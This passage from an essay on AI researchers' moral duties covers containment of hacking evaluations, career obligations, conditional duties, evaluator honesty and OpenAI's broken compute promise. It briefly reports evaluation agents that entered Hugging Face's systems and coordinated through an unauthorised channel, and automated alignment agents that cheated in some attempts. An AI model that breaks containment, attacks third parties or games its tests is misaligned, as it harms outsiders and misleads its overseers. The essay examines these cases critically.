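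Anthropic's failure is easier to judge. An incorrect set-up is an ordinary engineering mistake of the kind that an independent check before each run is meant to catch. That check was owed even though the first of these evaluations took place before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's case requires more caution, because even good barriers sometimes fail, so a failure does not prove negligence. Its monitoring failure is harder to excuse. Tens of thousands of messages passed through an unauthorised channel, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and four days after the victim had announced it. Unless the company had working alarms that failed unforeseeably, it omitted a precaution it owed. How much any employee was to blame depends on what that person knew and had the authority to check.

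A laboratory that learns its agents have entered someone else's systems must also tell the victims, which is McGinn's third responsibility. It does not have to build a separate data centre for each evaluation or give rival laboratories its containment software for free, though giving the software away would be admirable.

Containing a dangerous experiment is therefore a conditional obligation, a duty that falls only on those who choose to run one. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* notes that scientists who create or modify a pathogen become responsible for containing it. Likewise, no researcher has to run a hacking evaluation, but anyone who does must keep it away from other people's computers, however useful the results may be for safety. The standard also rises with experience. Whitbeck cites the engineer Henry Petroski, who argued that engineers learn from accidents, and adds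 that each accident widens the range of consequences they must foresee. A laboratory that lets its agents coordinate unobserved can no longer claim that the result was unforeseeable.

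## Is an AI researcher obliged to work on safety?

A duty of care requires people who create a risk to take precautions or stop. It doesn't require anyone to take up safety research. For example, a university researcher who writes software to recognise crop diseases endangers no one through her work, so she can meet her duty of care without working on AI safety at all. If she ought to move into safety research anyway, it must be because she has a duty to help, and that duty is harder to establish when helping would take up a career than when it would take an afternoon.

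### The drowning child

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but that is no excuse for leaving the child to die. Singer concluded that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do so. He thought it made no difference whether the victim was a neighbour's child or a stranger ten thousand miles away, or whether millions of other people could help too. He was writing about famine, but the principle extends easily to AI:

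1. A catastrophe caused by AI would be extremely bad.
2. If people can prevent something extremely bad without sacrificing anything of comparable importance, they ought to do so.
3. AI researchers can help to prevent such a catastrophe by moving into safety research, and they would not sacrifice anything of comparable importance.
4. So AI researchers ought to move into safety research.

Singer also offered a weaker principle, which requires us to help only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Almost everyone can accept it, but it rarely applies to career choices, because several years of a person's working life are morally significant. The argument therefore depends on the stronger principle.

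The argument also requires that researchers be able to prevent a catastrophe, and the comparison with the pond is weak here. The man at the pond will almost certainly save the child, whereas a single researcher can only make a catastrophe slightly less likely. If, for illustration, one career in safety research lowered the probability of human extinction by one in 100 million, it would save 80 of the eight billion people alive on average, which would make the career well worthwhile. But the true reduction could be a hundred times smaller, and nobody would be able to tell.

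Singer's principle isn't specific to AI either. Suppose a well-paid capability researcher gives $500,000 a year to a charity that saves one life for every $5,000. She saves 100 people a year, more than the safety researcher in the example saves in a career. Under Singer's principle, she should keep her job and go on giving, unless the job itself adds to the danger.

### When the stakes are very high

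The comparison changes if future people count, because extinction would also prevent every life that might have come later. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. Many philosophers deny that people must always do what is best, so Greaves and MacAskill added an argument that doesn't assume it, known as the stakes-sensitivity argument:

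1. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal cost is comparatively minor, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

The argument allows for acts beyond duty when the stakes are ordinary. In the terms of Muñoz's table, a person's prerogative to protect her own interests might have a weight of 10. She may then do nothing when the reasons for the best act also weigh 10, but not when they weigh 1,000. This seems right in extreme cases, since few people would say that a man may keep his arms if losing them would save a million lives.

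However, the stakes of a researcher's decision depend on how much she would reduce the risk of human extinction, not just on how bad extinction would be. If she lowers the probability by one in 100 million, the stakes of her decision are enormous only if she multiplies that number by the trillions of people who might live one day. Greaves and MacAskill recognise that some readers will refuse to let minute probabilities of vast benefits govern their choices, and Häggström was also hesitant to let them. Anyone who refuses can accept that high stakes create duties but deny that her own career choice has such high stakes.

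Even if a reader accepts the multiplication, her duty is less specific than it first appears. Safety research may be close to the best option, but so may pandemic prevention, and the argument gives her no reason to prefer one to the other.

### How much can morality ask of a career?

A researcher who accepts Singer's stronger principle has to do more than change jobs. She could also work at weekends and give away half her salary, and she would have to keep making sacrifices until the next one would hurt her about as much as it helped others. According to the demandingness objection, a moral principle this demanding must be mistaken. Bernard Williams gave an influential early version in 1973. He argued that people build their lives around projects they care about deeply, and that it is absurd to expect them to give up those projects whenever a calculation shows that doing so would produce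 more good overall. A mathematician who abandons a problem after twenty years loses such a project as well as a salary.

Thomas Nagel defended personal projects by distinguishing two sorts of reason. Everybody has a reason to want pain to stop, but only someone who wants to pass an exam has a reason to study for it. If such personal reasons sometimes outweigh the general good, a researcher may sometimes put her own project first. Shelly Kagan objected, much as Portmore's critics did, that giving the project up would then be irrational. Muñoz's prerogatives avoid this problem.

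David Sobel made a more fundamental criticism in 2007. The demandingness objection counts the burden on the person who must help, but a morality that lets her decline puts a burden, perhaps a far heavier one, on the people who die as a result. Anyone who says that only a morality requiring her to help is too demanding must already believe that requiring someone to bear a burden is worse than allowing someone else to suffer one. Many people do believe this, and it fits the common view that harming is worse than failing to help, but the objection assumes this belief and so can't establish it. The objection has much more force against a duty to give up nearly everything for safety than against a duty to give up something.

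Others reject the obligation because people should be free to choose their work. No government or employer should force a biologist into AI safety, but someone can have the right to take a job and still act wrongly in taking it, as a chemist may if she takes a job making cigarettes more addictive. The practical argument for free choice is more convincing. Research depends on curiosity and persistence, so someone who joins a safety team only out of guilt will probably do poor work and take a place that a keener person could have had.

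Finally, one can accept a duty to help but hold that it is imperfect, so the crop researcher might fulfil it by reducing hunger. This seems to be what most people owe, since nothing so far connects her more closely with AI than with any other danger. A duty to work on AI safety in particular needs a reason that applies to AI researchers and not to everybody else.

### Why AI researchers in particular?

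AI researchers might owe more than other people because they are better able to help. A doctor at the scene of a car crash has a duty that other passers-by lack, and her skill explains this duty better than her nearness does. Similarly, someone who understands how a large model learns can do safety work that a novelist can't.

Persson and Hedlund consider reversing the principle that "ought" implies "can", so that anyone who can help must help. They reject this as a general rule because being able to do something is not enough to make it a duty. But they find the reversed principle more reasonable when everybody agrees that a task needs doing and the only open question is who should do it. Even then, they would weigh the task's importance against what it demands of the individual, so that the most able don't carry an unreasonable share of the burden.

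A common complaint is that assigning responsibility by ability punishes people for having acquired a skill. Persson and Hedlund answer that responsibility brings influence as well as work, and many people want influence. This is partly right, since safety research can be an interesting and well-paid job. But they acknowledge that giving more responsibility to people who already have knowledge and power may make the distribution of influence more uneven. They add that guiding AI well may take knowledge of ethics or political science as much as technical skill. Responsibility based on ability would therefore fall on some people outside AI research, and not on every AI researcher.

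Past contribution gives a more specific reason. In debates on climate change, many people hold that those who caused the pollution should do most to clean it up. With AI, most of the possible damage lies in the future, so Persson and Hedlund adapt the idea to cover the creation of risk. On this version, people who have created risks, or are creating them now, have a greater responsibility than people who haven't. Applied to careers, the argument runs as follows:

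1. People who add to a serious risk to others owe more towards reducing it than bystanders do.
2. Capability researchers at frontier laboratories add to the risks from AI.
3. So they owe more towards reducing those risks than bystanders do.

In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, Matuschak (2023) describes how the prospect of contributing to a risk can change a person's view of it. He had long regarded AI risk as "someone else's problem", much like nuclear proliferation. Then he began to have ideas for systems built on language models, and wondered whether designing them, or even discussing them in public, would increase the danger. He thought that avoiding such models altogether might more or less mean giving up his career. He was still undecided when he wrote the note.

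Matuschak was asking whether he had to stop, which is a separate question from whether he had to help. A lorry driver whose tank leaks oil onto a road must stop the leak and do something about the oil already there, while a pedestrian who notices the oil need only give a warning. A capability researcher who resigns has stopped adding to the risk but has done nothing about the risk she already added.

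She might reply that her part was tiny. But even if a thousand people built the model, a small part of a large risk can be serious, and it still calls for a proportionate effort. She might say that nobody knew of the danger when she did the work. This is a better excuse for someone who left the field in 2012 than for someone who joined a frontier laboratory after its managers had published a list of the disasters they were testing for. She might also point to the good her models have done. That counts in her favour, but the people who benefit may not be the ones harmed.

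The argument from contribution still holds after these replies, but it supports a duty to reduce the risk without specifying how. A researcher could move to a safety team, spend part of each year on safety, or pay for other people's safety work. Moving is the obvious choice if her skills are harder to find than funding.

### What if half of the researchers refuse?

Suppose that making AI reasonably safe will take 2,000 person-years of research over the next decade, and that 1,000 researchers can do it. If they share the work equally, each owes two years. Now suppose that 500 of them refuse. The other 500 could respond in several ways.

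| Years from each willing researcher | Work done | Work left undone |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 3 | 1,500 years | 500 years |
| 4 | 2,000 years | none |

On Singer's principle, each willing researcher owes four years, provided that the extra two don't require her to sacrifice anything comparable to the harm they prevent. Liam Murphy, who developed the fair-share view in the 1990s, would say that she owes two. He regards helping others as a joint project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. Philip Pettit reached a similar conclusion about famine. He held that a person who has done her fair share can justify herself to others, and that the blame for what remains undone falls on those who did nothing.

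Murphy's limit is on how much a researcher must sacrifice, not on how many hours they must work. A researcher who enjoys safety work and would lose nothing by staying for another two years therefore can't use Murphy's view as a reason to leave.

The hardest case for Murphy involves two children drowning in a pond and two adults on the bank. One adult saves a child and the other walks away. The first adult has done her share, but hardly anyone thinks she may now leave the second child to drown. Murphy can say that leaving would show a horrifying indifference even if it broke no duty to help, but it is difficult to believe that the first adult has no such duty. The second child has not refused to do anything, and it seems wrong to let her die because the other adult walked away.

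The willing researchers don't automatically owe double, but they may owe more than two years each. They do if the unfinished work leaves people in serious danger and the extra time would be a small sacrifice. Their duty also depends on whether partial work helps. If 1,000 years of research would remove half of the danger, two years from each willing researcher is worth having whatever the others do. If half-finished work is useless, two years from each achieves nothing, and the willing must either find a way to finish or put their effort elsewhere.

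Equal shares were also a simplification. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 researchers helped to build frontier models and that each of them therefore owes three times as much as each of the others. If everyone took part, those 250 would owe four years each and the other 750 would owe one year and four months each. A capability researcher who gives four years is then doing only what she owed, whether or not others refuse to do their share.

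### Could safety research make things worse?

All these arguments assume that safety work reduces harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, challenge this with the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. When she is four feet up she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip. The chalk is a safety device, but it will only help her to climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet might break a bone, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so it is better not to give her the chalk. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

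1. *Certain failure:* AI will at some point fail disastrously, for instance by directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse:* the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. *Comparison:* we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. *Common decency:* we should not do what we expect to make things worse.

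It follows that we should not adopt safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers who dislike the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to safety in general, because sterilising a scalpel doesn't make later scalpels more dangerous.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, but their case depends on how far safety measures reduce its probability. Suppose that without safety measures AI will certainly fail and kill 100,000 people, and that with them any failure would come later and kill a million. The measures are then worth adopting only if they bring the probability of failure below 10 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the potential damage keeps growing, so safety would have to get ever closer to perfect. They doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and because preventing all harm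 takes precision that causing harm doesn't. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse could cause a disaster.

Other critics accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net does under a climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage is harder to undo than to prevent, and that such measures may also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that some of these measures might still be worth having, just as handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher but also give her something to grab as she fell.

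A third reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but is obviously the right thing to do. They respond that nobody can be sure later AI disasters will happen regardless, and that a safe-looking technology may attract money, bringing the final disaster closer. They also consider the hope that people will learn from failures, and reply that using chalk is a mistake on every climb if it is a mistake on one.

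The puzzle is more useful as a warning about particular kinds of work than as a case against safety research. Its premise that safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails is plausible for work that resembles chalk, such as making a model reliable enough to sell more widely without reducing its worst dangers. The premise is much less plausible for a test that leads a laboratory to cancel a release, which is more like persuading the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might support bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware. And nobody has shown that failure is certain. Still, a researcher can't assume that she reduces the risk simply by taking a safety job.

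### How much would one more person add?

The value of another safety researcher depends partly on how many there are already. In 2022 about 400 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations. By September 2025 there were roughly 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. These estimates miss many university researchers. Published research has grown faster. According to an automated classification, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, or 0.3 per cent of all accepted papers, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3 per cent, with one of that year's conferences still to come.

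Safety staff are still few compared with everyone else who works on AI. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This rough estimate looks low beside the count of 1,100, but her more important point is that investment in making models more powerful is far larger.

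Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists the main funders with its best guesses at what they give. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026, though the second figure covers catastrophic risks in general. The total for all the funders is about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another.

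The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total after giving nothing in 2025. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion during the year, but on medical research, jobs and community programmes as well as AI risks. Manifund notes that by November the foundation had still not published a list of the safety-related grants it was finalising in June.

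With more money available, experienced people become the scarcer resource. MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so promising candidates could not get in. It also found that automation was raising the standard a person had to reach to be useful.

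In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to do alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make models behave as people intend. The agents worked on ten known faults, including deception and flattery of the user. In each run, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing ways to retrain a small model, testing them and sharing the results. For every fault, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a further test that the agents had not seen.

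Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers covered seven of the faults, and the best automated method did better than the best human one on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

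An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the human researchers were paid $150. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck played a larger role. Two of the three authors work at or through Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Even so, a newcomer who plans to spend her career improving models' scores on established tests should expect strong, cheap competition from agents.

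The experiment covered only faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a test. They also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 attempts. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe two tasks that are harder to automate safely. One is judging whether an agent that behaves well in a test will also behave well in the world. The other is combining many results into one estimate of the danger, when those results may share the same hidden mistake. Human judgement is unreliable on both tasks, so training an agent to satisfy human reviewers may teach it to make the errors they are least likely to notice.

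Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, fear that automated research could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model that it sincerely believes is safe. This is a more concrete version of the worry about chalk. It also shows that another person could still add a great deal by devising tests for unfamiliar faults, checking automated research and deciding when the evidence is too weak to justify a release. These jobs need experience, so automation lowers the value of an extra beginner more than that of an extra expert.

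### Three researchers

The crop researcher has added little or nothing to the risks of frontier AI. If she moved into safety research, she would lose years of specialised knowledge and perhaps abandon students who depend on her, while her skills may be of only moderate use there. She has an imperfect duty to help others and can fulfil it through her work on hunger. Moving would therefore be supererogatory. But if a colleague asks her to check the statistics in a safety paper and she can do it in an hour, she should have a reason for saying no, because small contributions like this demand so little of her.

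A senior capability researcher at a frontier laboratory has added to the risk, has experience that safety teams lack, and may be able to change teams without leaving her employer or taking a large pay cut. She therefore has a duty to make a substantial effort to reduce the risk, and moving into safety research is the most natural way to do it. Unlike Olivia, she can't decline to move just because she doesn't want to. She can justify staying where she is if she would be bad at safety research, or if she can reduce the danger more by changing how her present team works.

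The newcomer has added nothing to the risk and has few skills yet, so she may become a doctor or a violinist without wronging anyone. Choosing safety research would usually be admirable but optional, especially as beginners now compete with cheap automated researchers for some of the work. But if she has equally good offers from a safety team and a capability team, and would be equally happy in either, she would sacrifice nothing significant by choosing safety. Even Singer's weaker principle then favours that choice, provided that she would do some good there. If she joins the capability team instead, she will start to acquire the same duty as her senior colleague.

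## When does a voluntary choice create a duty?

Many optional acts create duties. Nobody has to keep a dog, but people who keep one must feed it. Similarly, a newcomer to AI may become a violinist instead without wronging anyone, but if she joins a safety team and does careless work, her colleagues can fairly complain. These duties are conditional obligations, just as the passer-by at the collapsing building must save both people if he gives up his arms. They seem like common sense, but they are hard to state without discouraging people from doing good.

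### The All or Nothing Problem

Joe Horton devised that case for "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), with two children as the people in danger. He begins with two judgements about the passer-by that seem right:

1. He may do nothing, because saving anyone would cost him his arms.
2. He may not save only one child, because saving both would cost him no more.

Horton then adds a linking principle: if one act is permissible and another is wrong, people ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one. A third judgement follows:

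3. He ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

Suppose the passer-by dislikes one of the children and is willing to give up his arms to save the other, but not to save both. The third judgement counts against the only rescue he is willing to make, and if he follows it, two children die instead of one. Horton thinks the best moral view would surely not discourage him from saving that one child.

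Horton rejects the first judgement, but only for people who are willing to make the sacrifice. A man who would not lose his arms for anybody may walk past, but a man who would lose them for one child can't use that loss as an excuse for abandoning the other, so he must save both. If he refuses to save both, he should at least save one.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties for this answer. First, nobody would ever perform a supererogatory rescue, because anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, and on Horton's account that willingness already made the rescue a duty. Horton recognizes this and suggests that people can still go beyond duty in what they are willing to sacrifice. Second, on his account generous people have more demanding duties than selfish ones. Two passers-by might both keep their arms, though one was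 torn and would have been willing to lose them and the other never considered it. Horton must say that only the first did wrong. This is a serious flaw, because a laboratory could then reduce its duties by caring less.

Pummer instead rejects the linking principle, because he finds one of its implications absurd. He imagines a button that saves a hundred children and a second button that saves the same hundred and also spares another child the loss of a foot. Whoever presses either button dies in agony. Nobody has to press one, but pressing the first is wrong, since pressing the second would also save the foot and require no greater sacrifice. If the linking principle were true, a person who was not going to press the second button would have to let the hundred children die rather than press the first.

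He proposes conditional permissions instead. The passer-by ought to save both children or neither, but if he is not going to save both, he may save one or neither. If there are three children, the passer-by ought to save all three or none, and if he won't save all three, he may save two or none. Refusing the best option does not make every worse one acceptable, so his refusal to save three does not by itself permit him to save only one.

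This permission does not cover every partial rescue, because a partial effort can be defended as the next best thing only if it is better than no effort. In another of Pummer's cases, a person can give up both arms to save a child's left arm, or make the same sacrifice to save that arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm is arguably so disrespectful to the child left to die that it is worse than doing nothing. If so, someone who won't save the life should keep his own arms.

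### Does skipping lunch create a duty to be a hero?

Pummer later found a fault in his own principle. In *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, Muñoz and Pummer state it roughly as the claim that once a person has ruled out some act, another act is permissible if it was permissible anyway or if it is the best of those that remain. They test it on a case that Frances Kamm published in 1985, in which a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch. He may break the promise to save a stranger's life by sacrificing his legs, but he may not break it to sit at home. If he isn't going to the lunch, saving the stranger is the best act left and the only one that was permissible to begin with, so the principle implies that skipping lunch obliges him to give up his legs to save the stranger.

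The principle also fails when someone has ruled out behaving well. In one example, a man can press one of two buttons or neither. Either button would make a bystander, Alice, lose her legs. The second would also make him lose his own legs, but it would save Betty's life. Pressing either is wrong. If he is determined to press one anyway, it hardly follows that he must press the second. Muñoz and Pummer call such a requirement fanatical moral offsetting, though they grant that some philosophers will accept it.

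They fix this by looking only at the options that remain and weighing the reasons again. His wish to keep his legs can justify sitting at home instead of making a heroic rescue, but not instead of going to lunch, because he wouldn't lose his legs by going to lunch. The same method works for the collapsing building, once the passer-by has ruled out saving two. On Muñoz's figures, the reasons for saving one have a weight of 5, and the reasons and prerogatives for doing nothing have a combined weight of 11. The 5 does not outweigh the 11, so he need not save anyone. The reasons for doing nothing have a weight of only 1 without the prerogatives, which does not outweigh the 5, so he may save one.

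### From children to charities

Horton and Pummer both apply this reasoning to charity, holding that people who are going to give must, other things being equal, give where the money does the most good, even if they could permissibly have given nothing. McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, discusses a donor who left her money to organisations that care for dogs. If she could permissibly have burned the money, leaving it to them was supererogatory, yet on Horton and Pummer's view she ought to have chosen a cause that did more good. McMahan notes that philosophers who hold this view accept limits on how much effort a donor must spend finding the most effective charity.

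Thomas Sinclair objected in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?* (2018). According to Horton and Pummer's summary in *Suboptimal charity*, he thinks the view has counterintuitive implications and presupposes a broadly consequentialist morality, which judges acts mainly by how much good they do. They answer that the implications are no reason to reject the view and that they can revise their arguments to suit non-consequentialists. In *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Sinclair doubts that Pummer's later book on rescue can avoid controversial moral theory either.

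The argument is most convincing when the better option requires no extra sacrifice from the agent. This is true in the building case and sometimes true of a donation, but rarely true of a career. A researcher who is good at testing models and bored by policy would make a sacrifice by moving to policy work, even at the same salary. She does not have to find the most valuable safety job. But if two projects suit her equally well and one would plainly do far more good, choosing the less useful one for no reason seems like saving one child and leaving the second.

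### What do people take on when they join?

Nobody has to found a frontier laboratory, but anyone who does must test its models for dangerous abilities. A founder who finds the tests too expensive can meet this obligation by not building the models. *Puzzling conditional obligations* (2021) suggests that conditional duties naturally have a structure in which violating them is bad, but complying is no better than never being subject to them. For instance, people should keep their promises, but they have no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. Likewise, the duty to test gives nobody a reason to start a laboratory just to test its models well.

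Good work on a safety team does not fit this pattern, because the work is valuable in itself. The same blog post raises a puzzle about a similar duty, that of the rich to give to charity. If giving is good, people have just as much reason to become rich and give as to give once they are rich. Similarly, if a member of a safety team must do valuable research, it is unclear why she did not have to join the team.

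A researcher can decline a safety post because the work would take years of her career. Once she has accepted the post and the salary, doing the work properly requires little more sacrifice than doing it badly. She also holds a place that someone else could have filled, and her colleagues have stopped looking for another person to do her part. This is why joining can be optional while careful work afterwards is a duty. She doesn't have to stay forever, since she can leave and let someone else take over.

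### Can some safety work deserve more blame than none?

Three imaginary laboratories, all training frontier models, help to answer this.

| Laboratory | Testing that it owes | Optional safety research | Fair complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | It endangers people |
| B | All of it | None | None |
| C | All of it | $10 million on a weak project | It could have done far more good for the same money |

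Laboratory C chose its project for the publicity, although another project at the same cost would have done ten times as much good. Critics can therefore fault C in a way that they can't fault B, which did no optional research. Yet C did more good than B, just as a man who saves one child does more good than a man who saves none. A is more blameworthy than either, because a frontier laboratory that does no safety work at all neglects its duty of care.

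Whether an act is wrong is a separate question from whether denouncing it is useful. In practice, blame is often misplaced. A laboratory that publishes its test results gives critics something to criticise, while one that publishes nothing attracts less attention, so managers may conclude that silence is safer. Critics can avoid encouraging silence if they compare laboratories with one another as well as with the ideal, and criticise A most harshly. They can tell C that funding the weak project was better than funding none, but that it should have chosen the other one.

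However, some partial efforts don't deserve encouragement. If a laboratory runs a token test so that it can assure legislators that its model is safe, the legislators may drop a rule that would have protected people. Like saving only the left arm, running the test may be worse than doing nothing.

### The duties of an evaluator

A person hired to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities can unintentionally harm the people who rely on her work. She is like a surveyor who inspects a house for a buyer. He didn't build the house and had no duty to inspect it, but once he accepts the job, the buyer relies on him and stops looking for cracks. The evaluator's readers include executives deciding whether to release the model, governments and the public, and most of them can't repeat her work.

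An evaluator's duty of competence begins before the test. She must know enough about the danger she is testing for to recognise it, and she should decline work that she can't do, even if she badly needs the contract. She must also try seriously to bring out what the model can do, for example by giving it suitable tools and several attempts at each task, because a model that fails a hacking test after one poorly written instruction may succeed after several better ones.

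Honest reporting requires disclosing a test's limits as well as avoiding false statements. In April 2025 METR reported on o3, a model that OpenAI was about to release. It disclosed that it had relatively little time, that it tested the model only with simple supporting software, and that more effort might well have drawn out better performance. Without these disclosures, readers could have mistaken the results of a short test for the most the model could do.

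An evaluator must also refuse to lend her credibility to a test she knows is weak. Suppose 1,000 models are awaiting release and 100 of them have a hidden hacking ability. Two tests are available, and neither ever raises a false alarm.

| Test | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models that pass | Share of passing models that are dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Thorough | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |

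Ten per cent of the models were dangerous to begin with, so a pass on the weak test should reassure people very little. If the laboratory announces only that independent experts tested its model and found nothing, readers will probably assume the test was something like the thorough one. The evaluator may run the weak test if she states plainly how much it would miss, and this is often better than no test. She must not run it and then let the laboratory advertise a clean result. If the laboratory insists on leaving out her statement of what the test would miss, she should withhold her name.

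### Why does a promise bind?

An evaluator acquires duties by taking a job. A promise creates duties more directly, because its purpose is to make an otherwise optional act obligatory. In Benn's example, someone who promises to visit a friend in hospital must visit, but not necessarily on Tuesday at half past two, because the promise covers a type of act and leaves the details open. A laboratory that promises outside testing can similarly choose the testers and the date. It can also exceed its promise, like a person who promises £100 and gives £200.

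Philosophers disagree about why breaking a promise is wrong. David Hume, and later John Rawls, pointed to the social practice of promising. Everyone benefits from the practice, so people who use it and then ignore its rules exploit those who follow them. T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that the wrong lies in betraying an assurance. If I deliberately lead you to count on me for something you want, I must provide it unless you release me. On another view, my promise gives you authority over my choice, and I can't take that authority back without your consent.

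The accounts differ when nobody believes the promise. Suppose a laboratory has broken so many pledges that the public ignores the next one. It has assured no one, so Scanlon's account has trouble explaining why it must keep its word. Hume and Rawls can still say that it is abusing a practice from which it benefits. This seems the better verdict, since a company should not be able to escape its promises by breaking enough of them. In most real cases the accounts agree, because people do believe the promises. Researchers choose employers partly because of their safety pledges, and legislators may refrain from passing a law because companies have promised to do what it would require.

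Several changes can release a laboratory from a pledge. The people it made the pledge to can cancel it, though it is unclear who could cancel a promise made to the whole public. Keeping the promise may become impossible, or pointless, as when a much better test replaces the one the laboratory promised to run. A weightier consideration may also override the pledge, because the duty to keep a promise is pro tanto. As in Kamm's case, that consideration need not itself be a duty. A laboratory might lend hospitals under cyberattack the computers it had promised to safety researchers, even though it had no duty to help the hospitals. It could not justify taking the same computers for a new product. Even with a good justification, it would owe the researchers an explanation and, if possible, the same computing time later.

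A promise does not stop binding just because it becomes burdensome to keep. People ask for promises because they fear that the other party will later find it convenient to do something else, and a pledge that lapsed whenever it became burdensome would not protect them against that. A promisor also cannot escape the duty by making the promise impossible to keep. In the merge-and-assist clause of its charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building highly capable AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an account of OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft in which Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, made preserving this clause his first demand. Altman agreed, but Amodei then discovered that the deal would let Microsoft block any merger. According to this account, Altman at first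 denied that the provision existed and now says that he doesn't remember the exchange. If the account is accurate, OpenAI undermined its promise well before the time came to keep it.

### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being the processing power needed to train and study models. OpenAI had no duty to choose that figure, but once the company had announced it, researchers could plan their work around it.

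Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it had received far less than the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra processors. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and five of the sources supported Leike's account. One source differed from the others only in saying that the shortage began earlier.

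OpenAI could point out that its promise had no timetable. Kahn reports that the team never learned whether the figure meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. If the 20 per cent were spread evenly over four years, the team would have been due a little over 4 per cent by the time it closed, after about ten months. So never coming near 20 per cent does not by itself prove a breach. The repeated refusals are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the company was not following even a slow schedule. Closing the team also meant that it could not receive most of its share later. And a company should not benefit from vagueness in a promise it worded itself.

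After five American senators asked in July 2024 whether OpenAI would honour its promise, Altman restated it on 1 August, writing that the company was committed to allocating at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This sounds more generous because it is no longer limited to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But OpenAI could now count the routine testing of new products, which it already owed under its duty of care. Doing that testing would not fulfil the promise, just as repaying an old debt of £100 would not fulfil a new promise to give a friend £100.

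The original amount would now be small for OpenAI. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. If the 2023 figure is close to what OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, 20 per cent of it is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of its capacity in 2025. The promised amount may be larger, since "secured" could include processors OpenAI had ordered but not received. On the public evidence, OpenAI broke its promise to the Superalignment team. It could still keep the promise to the public before the four years end in July 2027 by giving the same resources to research on controlling highly intelligent systems and publishing the figures.

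### The promises made at Seoul

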